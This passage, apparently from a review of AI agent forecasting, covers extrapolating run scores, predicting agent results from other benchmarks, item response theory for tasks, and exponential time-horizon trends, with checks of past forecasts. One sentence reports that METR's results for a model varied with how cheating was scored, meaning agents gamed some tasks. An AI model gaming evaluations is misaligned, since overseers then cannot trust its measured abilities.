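| Assume the last early score will not change | 3.10 |
| Shared curve with an adjustment for each model | 2.66 |
| Separate time curve for each model | 2.52 |
| Shared curve with five outside components | 2.31 |

The outside benchmarks seem to help a little, though less than they appear to in the table. Zheng and colleagues chose five components partly from the errors on later checkpoints. When they chose the number of components from early data alone, the error was 2.43 to 2.49, barely lower than with the separate curves. Using the last score as the prediction also beat the five-component method in two of the ten categories, systems optimisation and software engineering.

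One general-ability score was not enough for this task. With only the first component, the error was 4.86 points, considerably worse than assuming no further progress. The individual weights are hard to interpret because the formula has six adjustable numbers but is fitted to the starting scores of at most five models. Many combinations of weights fit equally well, and the fitting program is biased toward small ones.

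Outside scores could be misleading even where they match perfectly. In software engineering, the models' ranking on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, exactly matched their ranking by how often they improved late in a run. With five models and no ties, two unrelated rankings would match exactly 1 time in 120. The researchers examined 29 benchmarks in each of ten categories, so some perfect matches could be coincidences.

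This extrapolation was also fairly easy, because the forecasts covered less than one further doubling of time and the fit already included the same models' earlier scores on the same tasks. The test therefore provides no direct evidence that a new model's progress can be predicted from its outside scores alone. The forecasts were also for category averages, which are smoother than the results of individual tasks or runs.

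### Why a single run is harder to predict

Average scores rose in every recorded interval in all ten categories, but fewer and fewer models improved. On an average task, 83% of models improved in the first interval and 48% in the last, while the average score rose from 38.3 at the end of the first interval to 44.9 at the end of the last. The share of models improving fell partly because of how the researchers divided the time. The first interval doubled the time an agent had spent, while the last added only a fifth or a quarter. If scores grow with the logarithm of time, we should expect fewer improvements in the last interval.

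The decline still matters to someone forecasting the next few hours of one run. For example, ten tasks might gain an average of two points. If every task gains exactly two, a forecast of two points is correct for each task. If one task gains 20 and the other nine gain nothing, the same forecast has a root-mean-square error of six points across the tasks, even though it is correct for the average.

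Zheng and colleagues used the average gain predicted by their curves to estimate how often tasks improve. When the predicted gain is already small, halving it cuts the number of tasks that improve by about 70%. These estimates were slightly more accurate than estimates based on elapsed time alone, with a mean squared error in probability of 0.207 compared with 0.219.

A run's own history can help decide when to stop it. One stopping rule uses the run's current score, its recent gains, how long it has gone without improving, and how other models' scores grew. In a replay of 492 finished AutoLab runs, the rule stopped each run when the expected gain no longer justified continuing. At a 30% saving in time, it kept 97.3% of the average final score, while stopping every run at a preset point kept 89.9%.

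On EdgeBench, the corresponding figures were 96.8% and 94.7%. The advantage may be smaller there because the public data contain only average curves for each model and task, which don't show when individual runs improved. The researchers have not yet released their individual AutoLab runs, so nobody else can verify the larger advantage there.

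## Predicting agent scores from other tests

Some researchers have predicted agent scores well from ordinary benchmarks, even though long runs, small samples and different scaffolds affect those scores. The best evidence comes from Ruan and colleagues, who used only the results of weaker models to predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on two collections of agent tasks, *AgentBench* (2023) and *AgentBoard* (2024). In *AgentBench*, a model's score is a weighted average over all the environments. *AgentBoard* has nine kinds of task in 1,013 environments, including games, websites and simulated physical worlds.

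Ruan and colleagues reduced each model's scores on seven ordinary benchmarks to three principal components, then fitted a sigmoid to predict its score on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They left the top tenth of models out of each fit, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. These models scored more than ten points above the models used in the fit, but the predictions were still close to their actual scores. HumanEval, which asks a model to write short Python functions, had a large weight on both collections. General knowledge also mattered on AgentBench, and school mathematics on AgentBoard.

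People want forecasts like this one, which go from weaker models to stronger ones and from cheap tests to expensive ones. But there are only three predictions here, two of them about GPT-4, and each is an average over many different tasks. The method also needs the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so it can't be used until the model has been trained. Ruan and colleagues published some formulas before newer models came out and checked them four months later on 20 new models, but the results they highlight from that check are for tasks that need no tools, such as arithmetic and unscrambling words.

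The agent tasks were also short. AgentBench estimates that its problems take 5 to 50 turns to solve. If step accuracy is 99% and a forecaster expects 99.5%, a forecast based on the formula p^n will be about 9 points too high on a 20-step task and 24 points too high on a 100-step task. Ruan and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that general ability carries over to acting through tools, but weak evidence that the same method would work for tasks with hundreds of steps.

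### Six ways to forecast a score

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast the scores of agents that did not exist yet. They compared six methods, each starting from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two of the methods predict the benchmark score directly with a sigmoid. The other four first predict a general-ability score with a straight line, then use a sigmoid to convert it to a benchmark score. The general-ability score is either the first principal component of other benchmark results or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena.

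To illustrate a two-step forecast, suppose the best Elo rating rises by 100 points a year, and each 100 points triples the odds of passing a task. If the best model passes 50% of tasks today, the forecast is 75% in one year and 90% in two. If next year's Elo rating were 50 points lower or higher than predicted, the one-year forecast would be about 63% or 84%.

Pimpale and colleagues were interested in the best model available at a given time, so they fitted the straight lines only to record-setting models, those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten. They fitted the second step to all models because they assumed that ability and benchmark score are related in the same way for weak and strong models.

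They then backtested the methods on 38 models with results on six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for record-setting models, in percentage points.

| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
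| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did well here, although it is a poor predictor for models in general. In a separate test on all models, predicting scores from the date alone gave an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for the Elo rating and 6.8 for the principal component. Developers release both weak and strong models every month, so models with similar dates can have very different scores. The date is a better predictor of the best model's score because that score depends on the progress of the whole field.

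The six benchmarks in the backtest were question-and-answer tests on mathematics, graduate-level science, following instructions and similar skills, and none required a model to use tools. The backtest therefore supports the first step, from date to general ability, but it doesn't show whether an Elo rating predicts an agent's score. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers in a conversation, and a model could give good answers there without being good at correcting its own mistakes forty commands into a run.

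The test periods were also short, some only two months, and few models in each period set a record, so the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 points could easily be noise. Pimpale and colleagues based their agent forecasts on release date and Elo rating, mainly because both are public for nearly all leading models, while developers often keep training compute secret.

### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, and RE-Bench, all of which test agents. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts, and the fitted curve levels off at 1.67, an estimate of the best achievable score.

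They ran 17 models on the first two benchmarks with a simple scaffold that had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. They therefore made a low-elicitation forecast from their own runs and a high-elicitation forecast that added public leaderboard results. For RE-Bench they had only METR's scores for eight models, which METR had obtained without much elicitation, so they made a single forecast.

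| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | High score expected | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The high-elicitation intervals are about two years long for SWE-bench Verified and three for Cybench, while the interval for RE-Bench is nearly eight years long. With only eight models, a bootstrap would give a wide interval for any kind of task, so the longer RE-Bench interval doesn't prove that research tasks are less predictable than bug fixes. All the intervals extend further towards late dates than early ones. They cover only the uncertainty from having few models, so they would be too narrow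 if the link between Elo rating and agent score changed.

Elicitation mattered as much as all of that measured uncertainty. With the simple scaffold, the expected date for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was January 2028, 22 months later than with the best scaffolds. On Cybench the delay was only six months. Pimpale and colleagues think this was because people had put far less work into getting good scores on Cybench. If so, the high-elicitation forecast for Cybench was probably too low.

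### How the forecasts turned out

The forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified was fairly good. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 80.9%, a new record according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. The forecast was about 6 points above that score, a smaller error than the 9.5 points typical of the backtest. A forecast of no progress beyond Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.2% would have been 19 points too low.

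The miss looks larger when measured by failures, because the forecast implied that the best agent would fail 13% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 19%, nearly 50% more. The miss was small when measured in time. The forecasts of 87% for January and 90% for March imply a curve that passes 81% in about October 2025, so the real score came roughly one or two months late. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they didn't account for models that reason at length before answering. On this benchmark the forecast was too high even though such models had become standard.

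Faulty tasks may be part of the reason. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that failed all of these faulty tasks and solved everything else would score about 84%. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores could approach 100%, so their forecast for January was already above this rough limit.

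Agents can exceed this limit, because an agent can pass a faulty test if its solution resembles the original one. It can also pass if the original solution was in the model's training data, and the audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A score of 80.9% could therefore understate an agent's ability on some tasks and overstate it on others. The forecast was close to the published score, but this is a weaker success than closely predicting the agents' real ability to fix bugs.

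The other January forecasts need more careful comparisons. The 54% forecast for SWE-bench Verified applies to a simple scaffold with a limit of 50 messages, so a score from a developer's own scaffold can't confirm or refute it. A fair check would run the models of January 2026 with the original scaffold and limits. Even then, people could disagree about what counts as low elicitation, because the low forecast was meant to exclude lengthy reasoning, and most leading models reasoned at length by default by 2026.

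Cybench scores depend on similar choices, including how many attempts an agent gets at each challenge. For RE-Bench, METR's time horizon data contain pass rates for the models of that time. But the forecast of 0.73 is for an average score relative to human experts, which can't be calculated from a pass rate without the underlying scores. An agent that passes few runs could still average well above or below 0.73, depending on how close its failed runs came to passing.

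### Estimating a time horizon from other benchmarks

METR's evaluations are slow, so people often guess a new model's time horizon from scores that are already public. In February 2026, one forecaster tried this for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 by extending the Epoch Capabilities Index with four more benchmarks. The new index used ten benchmarks of difficult reasoning or agent tasks. The forecaster then fitted a line from the index to the logarithm of METR's horizon, using eight models from 2025 and giving more weight to the most capable ones.

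The line closely matched METR's horizons for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but both models were among the eight used to fit it. Predicting horizons for the two new models was harder because their developers had published few comparable scores. GPT-5.3 Codex had results on three of the benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.6 on four. The only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they scored 65% and 63% respectively.

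The first estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex was close to 8.7 hours, the average guess in an informal poll the forecaster had run. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was far above the poll average of 7.9 hours, mainly because the model scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the index rated as the hardest of the ten benchmarks. The forecaster did not believe this estimate, suspecting that developers publish the results that make their models look best. The forecaster instead guessed about 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex.

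Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many of the benchmarks. Adding this one model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-bench Pro look harder, which moved GPT-5.3 Codex from behind Claude Opus 4.6 to slightly ahead of it, although neither had new results. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of both at 11 hours, again largely because of ARC-AGI-2.

For example, in the formula of Ho and colleagues, a model that scores 70% on a benchmark with a steepness of 3 has an ability about 0.28 above the benchmark's difficulty. If the difficulty is 2.5, the model's ability is 2.78. If a new model then does unexpectedly well on the same benchmark and the fit lowers the difficulty to 2.3, the first model's ability drops to 2.58, though its score is still 70%. If the time horizon doubles with each 0.2 gain in ability, the first model's estimated horizon halves. A model with results on 20 benchmarks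 would hardly be affected, but Claude Opus 4.6 had results on only four.

METR's early 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to show how good the estimates were. The poll's average, the forecaster's guess and the 11 hours for Gemini would all fit inside it. The fitted line has the same problem, because the eight horizons used to fit it were also uncertain.

The choice of tasks can also shift every estimate in the same direction. At the time, horizons based on another benchmark, WeirdML, were almost four times as long as METR's, though they were growing at a similar rate. Predicting METR's figure therefore means predicting how agents will do on METR's particular tasks, which depends only partly on general ability. Zheng and colleagues also found this when forecasting progress during a run.

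### Which tasks will an agent solve?

Predicting an average score leaves open which tasks the agent will complete, and someone with a particular job to do may care more about that. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted results on individual programming tasks. They started from *item response theory*, a method for analysing exams that gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. Their version splits an agent's ability into one number for the model and another for the scaffold:

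P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + s − d)))

Here P is the probability of success, m is the model's ability, s is the scaffold's ability and d is the task's difficulty. If m is 1, s is 0.5 and d is 1.5, the agent has a 50% chance of success. Switching to a scaffold with s = 1 raises that to 62%. On an easier task with d = 0.5, the same switch raises the chance from 73% to 82%.

Splitting ability in this way makes it possible to combine leaderboards even when they have no agent in common, because they often share some models and scaffolds that link their results.

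Ordinary item response theory can estimate difficulty only for tasks that agents have already attempted. To predict the difficulty of new tasks, Ge and colleagues described each task with numbers and fitted a linear formula relating those numbers to the known difficulties. Some of the numbers came from a language model that graded each task on 15 questions, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easily the result can be checked. The others came from an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a language model produces to represent text. The inputs included the problem statement, the project's code, the tests and the correct solution.

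Ge and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that the method gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares their predictions with a simple baseline, such as the agent's average success rate on other tasks, and with an upper bound from fitting the same kind of formula to all the results, including the hidden ones.

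| What was new | Benchmark | Baseline | Prediction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| The tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| The tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| The tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| The pairing of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| The pairing of model and scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
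| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

The predictions were best for new pairings of a model and a scaffold that had each appeared in other agents. Even the baseline, which used only other agents' success rates on each task, did well on these pairings. Tasks differ so much in difficulty that knowing which ones are hard is enough to predict most of any agent's results.

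Predictions for a whole new benchmark were much worse. They closed about 30% of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound, or nearly 40% when Ge and colleagues left out the embeddings and used only the 15 grades. Ge and colleagues describe the predicted difficulties as a coarse first estimate. GSO, one of the two hidden benchmarks, asks agents to make software run faster, while the tasks used for fitting mostly involve fixing bugs or working in a terminal. A company that wants to predict results on its own unusual projects is probably in a similar position.

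AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a high AUC shows that a method can rank tasks by difficulty, but not that it can predict an agent's final score. Suppose a method gives an agent a 90% chance of success on easy tasks and a 60% chance on hard ones, when the true chances are 30% and 10%. It would have the same AUC as a method that gave the correct chances, but it would predict several times too many successes.

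The best predictions also used information such as the correct solution and the tests, which a benchmark's designer has but someone planning a new project usually doesn't. When the language model graded tasks from the problem statement alone, AUC on SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.845 to 0.786. On GSO, leaving out the correct solution lowered AUC from 0.774 to 0.728. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, using only the problem statement made little difference, lowering AUC from 0.799 to 0.789.

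The method can't predict scores for a new model or a new scaffold, since it has no ability score for either. A forecaster would first have to estimate the new model's ability, for example from its release date as Pimpale and colleagues did, and any error in that estimate would affect the predictions for every task. The formula also assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. This seems to hold well enough on these leaderboards, but it failed for OpenCode in Liu and Han's tests. Ge and colleagues warn that it may fail more often as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

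The time a task takes people could also be used to estimate its difficulty. According to Ge and colleagues, *Bridge* (Fengyuan Liu and others, 2026) found that difficulty scores rise linearly with the logarithm of human time, and used this to convert ordinary benchmark results into time horizons. The conversion may be unreliable for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the range where Nguyen and Fithian's curve is flat.

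### Running a few tasks instead of all of them

Once an agent exists, testers can use the predictions of Ge and colleagues to decide which tasks to run. A full run of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. In *adaptive testing*, a program estimates the agent's ability after each task and next picks the task on which the agent's chance of success is closest to 50%, because a task the agent is almost certain to pass or fail would reveal very little.

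Ge and colleagues tried this on 30 pairings of model and scaffold, starting from the ability that the formula predicted for each. Before the agent attempted any tasks, the average error was 0.79 on the ability scale, so a task with a predicted 50% chance of success could have an actual chance of about 31% or 69%. Without that starting estimate, they needed to run about ten tasks in random order to reach the same accuracy. After about 40 tasks, all the methods they compared were about equally accurate. If every task costs the same, 40 tasks would cost about $28 to $40.

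Forty tasks are therefore enough to estimate an agent's performance reasonably well on a benchmark whose task difficulties are known, and the starting estimate soon stops mattering. This approach suits long tasks less well because each run costs far more, and because few agents have attempted them, which leaves the tasks' difficulties uncertain.

### Small tests of persistence and adaptability

Another option, which uses fewer resources, is to test the abilities that long tasks rely on. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues suggested in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) that agents need persistence, dexterity and adaptability before they can do long tasks reliably. They wrote programs that generate simple tests of each. One test of adaptability, based on one from developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. Three other tests had correlations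 above 0.8. One test takes only about ten steps but correlated strongly with many others that take hundreds.

If this holds up, a test wouldn't have to be long to predict results on longer tasks, at least when the aim is to compare models. That would be useful because a ten-step test is short enough to repeat hundreds of times, and a program can generate new versions that no model has seen in training.

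A correlation can be high by chance when there are few models. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.95 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to 0.99. Choosing the test with the highest correlation from several also overstates how well that test predicts agent scores. Brown and colleagues report that their predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars, and they call the results preliminary.

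A high correlation also doesn't show that adaptability makes agents succeed. Scores on even unrelated benchmarks tend to be correlated, because more capable models do better at most things. To show that a test of persistence measures something beyond general ability, researchers would have to predict agents' scores from general ability alone, then check whether adding the test reduces the error on new models. A better check would be to compare two models with the same general ability but different persistence, and see whether the more persistent one does better on long tasks.

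### Whether a ranking carries over to new tasks

All these methods assume that agents that do well on one set of tasks will do well on another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks should test this assumption directly. It proposes that leaderboards rank agents by *predictive validity*, which it defines as the correlation between the ranking on a benchmark's own tasks and the ranking on tasks outside it.

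Their main evidence is a competition with 149 teams, whose agents handled the operation and maintenance of industrial equipment. Teams could see their scores on public tasks, and the organisers then scored the final entries on hidden ones. On the planning track, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams had a correlation of 0.69. On the execution track, the correlation for 13 teams was −0.13, so the public ranking did not help predict the hidden one. The 95% interval for the execution track runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

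Even on the planning track, hidden scores were 11.3 points lower than public ones on average. The 20 teams also had only eight different public scores, so many teams were tied and their order was partly arbitrary. Patel and colleagues cite a separate comparison of six agent benchmarks in which the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

These correlations look much worse than those of Ruan and colleagues or Brown and colleagues, but competing teams may differ much less in ability than a collection of weak and strong models does. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.9 across a wide range of models. Among models whose scores on the first test vary only a quarter as much, the correlation would be about 0.46, because the differences in ability would be smaller while luck and special strengths would affect scores as much as before. A method that easily separates GPT-4 from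 much weaker models may therefore be little help in choosing among the three best agents at a given time.

Small changes to the tasks can also greatly change a single agent's score. In PHMForge, a benchmark of 99 maintenance problems by Patel and colleagues, agents passed 84.1% of tasks about bearings but only 42.7% of tasks about motors in the same format. When the requests were vaguer, as a real operator's might be, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. A forecast based on the agent's score on precise requests about bearings would have been far too high for motors or for vaguer requests.

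They propose three tests of whether a ranking carries over to other tasks. The easiest hides a random sample of a benchmark's tasks and checks whether results on the rest predict the ranking on the hidden ones. A harder one hides a whole category, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewrites the tasks without changing what the agent has to do, such as by renaming a machine or adding irrelevant details. An agent that really solved the original should also solve the rewritten version.

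Patel and colleagues also state in advance that they would accept their concern was mistaken if, for instance, rankings inside and outside the benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.85 on two of the three tests. Their position also requires that the top three agents drop out of the top five on hidden tasks in at least 10% of trials. That could happen by luck if the hidden set is small and the agents' scores are close, so researchers would also need to calculate how often luck would produce this result.

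Patel and colleagues' proposed formula for ranking agents is less convincing. It starts with an agent's average score and subtracts penalties for unstable rankings and for variation between tasks, measured as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its task scores. With pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that passes 20% of tasks has a gap of zero, because both percentiles are failures, while an agent that passes 70% has the largest possible gap. The better agent would therefore get the larger penalty for variation, and would rank below the worse one if that penalty had enough weight. Patel and colleagues have not fixed the weights and say the formula may change.

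They have not yet run the full study, and all the evidence from their own work comes from industrial maintenance. They also have no data on how well any ranking predicts results in actual use, such as how often a human operator has to overrule the agent.

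## Forecasting from trends over time

Most of the methods in the previous section need at least a few scores from the new model. To predict how models that don't exist yet will perform, forecasters often use only a release date. For each model that led the field when it came out, they plot the logarithm of its time horizon against its release date, then fit a straight line to the points and extend it. Pimpale and colleagues also started from release dates, but first used them to predict Elo ratings.

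A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon grows by the same factor in every equal period. If D is the time it takes to double, the forecast is

h(T) = h₀ × 2^(T/D)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start and T is the time since then. METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling time of about seven months, which multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year. A doubling time of four months would multiply it by eight.

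### Why growth might be exponential

If an agent's hazard rate is constant throughout a task, as Ord proposes, halving that rate doubles the horizon, just as halving the error rate per step doubles the number of steps an agent can complete. This suggests that the horizon will grow exponentially if developers cut the hazard rate by the same proportion every year.

The hazard rate probably isn't constant across task lengths, but steady proportional cuts to it still produce exponential growth in the 50% horizon. On a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, for example, halving the hazard rate at every task length multiplies the horizon by 3.2, compared with 2 if the rate were constant.

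It is less clear why the hazard rate should fall steadily. Perhaps each halving requires multiplying training data and computation by a fixed factor. If that factor is three, the horizon doubles each time developers triple both, so if tripling starts to take 14 months instead of seven, doubling will too. A line fitted to dates would not predict that slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that it is purely an observed pattern, because release dates play no part in estimating the horizons.

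### Slower and faster curves

METR fitted three curves to the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fit much better than the linear or hyperbolic curve. It also considered a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off. METR rejects the logistic curve because growth in horizons has shown no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early data would enormously change the predicted ceiling.

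Uncertainty in estimates of time horizons makes it hard to rule out a ceiling. If horizons eventually level off at 1,000 hours, logistic growth will be only 1.2% slower than exponential growth when they reach 12 hours. With a ceiling of 10,000 hours, it will be 0.1% slower. Neither difference is detectable when the estimates are uncertain by a factor of two.

Growth could also speed up. In METR's note on the limitations of time horizons, Kwa mentions the argument that an AI with fully general ability would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. If the first doubling took 196.5 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite in about 5.4 years. If each took 5% less time, this would take nearly 11 years.

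The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a forecasting model with a parameter for this effect. Kwa reports that changing it can move the predicted arrival of the first AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on which value is right.

### Where to start the line

Even if growth is assumed to be exponential, the forecast depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes. In the table published in January with its enlarged task collection, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for models since 2019 and 88.6 days for models since 2024. Extending each trend by one year from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 gives a horizon of about 19 hours at the slower rate and about 93 hours at the faster one.

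| Time after November 2025 | Doubling every 196.5 days | Doubling every 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 year | 19 hours | 93 hours |
| 2 years | 70 hours | 1,610 hours |

The starting value predates METR's March correction. Reducing it by up to 20% would lower every figure in the table by the same percentage, a small change compared with the fivefold gap after one year.

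A trend fitted over a long period includes more models, so a lucky or unlucky result for any one of them has less effect. But it also gives weight to models like GPT-2, built when developers trained models very differently. A trend fitted over a short period reflects a recent change in the rate of progress sooner, but noise is more likely to look like such a change.

METR describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It did not re-estimate models from before 2023 on its new tasks, so it could not directly compare growth rates on the old and new tasks over the whole period.

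Leading models crossed the flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's curve between March 2023 and December 2024. Horizons grew rapidly in that period, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 40 minutes for o1, but part of that growth may come from the tasks rather than from greater ability. Horizons kept growing quickly after models left the flat stretch, however, which would mean that ability was then improving faster than before.

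Noise in the latest data points affects a trend most when the trend is fitted to a short period. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Because the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, he concludes that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

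When a trend line is drawn through only two models, uncertainty about one of them can greatly change the estimated doubling time. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours six months later, which implies a doubling time of three and a half months. At the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be more than ten months, and at the upper end it would be about six weeks. A fit to a dozen models is much less sensitive to any one estimate, but the last few models still affect its slope more than those in the middle.

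### How the forecasts turned out

METR's own trend line has the longest record. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, according to Kwa's note for METR, whereas a doubling time of seven months predicts growth of 2.4 times. The paper also projected that horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. That is five doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes. The slower of the two later trends would reach it in mid-2028 and the faster in early 2027.

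On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, published a forecast of the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

Within weeks, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had been released, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that figure literally, but of the 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

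That is a large revision to make after one new model. Going from 12 hours to 24 takes one doubling, which would happen by late August even on the slower trend (since 2019). Going from 12 to 100 takes about three doublings, or nine months on the faster trend (since 2024). Her new guess therefore roughly matches the faster trend, while her old one was closer to the slower trend.

METR's later measurements haven't settled which guess was better. Its June results for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored cheating, so they are compatible with both.

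A panel of experts fared worse on the 80% horizon. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them in April and May 2026, their median forecast for the best 80% horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, 18 minutes short of that forecast. At the slower doubling time, the horizon would reach 3.4 hours in less than four weeks and about seven hours by the end of December. METR's estimate is uncertain by more than 18 minutes, so it doesn't establish exactly how close the forecast was to coming true, but the forecast left room for almost no progress in the last eight months of the year.

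AISI had a similar experience with cybersecurity. It first estimated that the length of cyber tasks that agents can complete doubled every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold increase per year. It later shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, a 5.9-fold increase per year. Two newer models exceeded both trends.

A model can exceed a trend without changing its slope. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model that reaches twice the predicted length has arrived 4.7 months early. If later models stay at twice the old trend, progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate. If their ratio to the old trend keeps growing, the doubling time has shortened. Two models released close together are not enough to tell which has happened.

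All four forecasts were too low or looked too low soon after publication. Three of them concern the same few months of 2026, so they are weaker evidence than four separate tests would be. A forecaster who responded by always choosing the steepest recent slope could also forecast too high. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the original *AI 2027* chart showed a scenario of unusually fast progress in which agents, by late 2026, could complete tasks that take people months, on a scale like METR's. The scenario's creators have since updated their forecasts.

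### A year after Claude Opus 4.5

The one-year forecasts of 19 and 93 hours were for November 2026. Both exceed the 16-hour limit of METR's January tasks, so those tasks could not show which was closer. The longer tasks in METR's November update are better suited to comparing them. Newsroom America reports that METR found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Kinniment and colleagues also wrote in the update's title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

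An indirect estimate falls between the two forecasts. Naam cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that gives the most capable available models a horizon of 30 to 40 hours. If this refers to a 50% success rate, horizons doubled every four to five months after Claude Opus 4.5. Todd converted scores on Anthropic's internal capability index into task lengths instead of timing agents on longer tasks, so his estimate assumes that the old relationship between the index and the horizon still holds.

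The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a rise of 15 points a year would double the horizon every four months. A rise 1.9 times as fast would double it about every two months.

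Applying this to the whole field would be a mistake, because one company can speed up by catching up with its rivals, and Naam thinks Anthropic partly did. Whether the faster rate will last also depends partly on its cause. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check METR's view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

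The models behind that acceleration were also unreleased, so they would not appear on a chart of public models. A line fitted to release dates predicts what developers will release. If a developer holds a model back for six months, its point moves six months to the right, even though the model's abilities haven't changed. METR's chart is incomplete even for public models, and in early September it still had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

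### Errors in the slope

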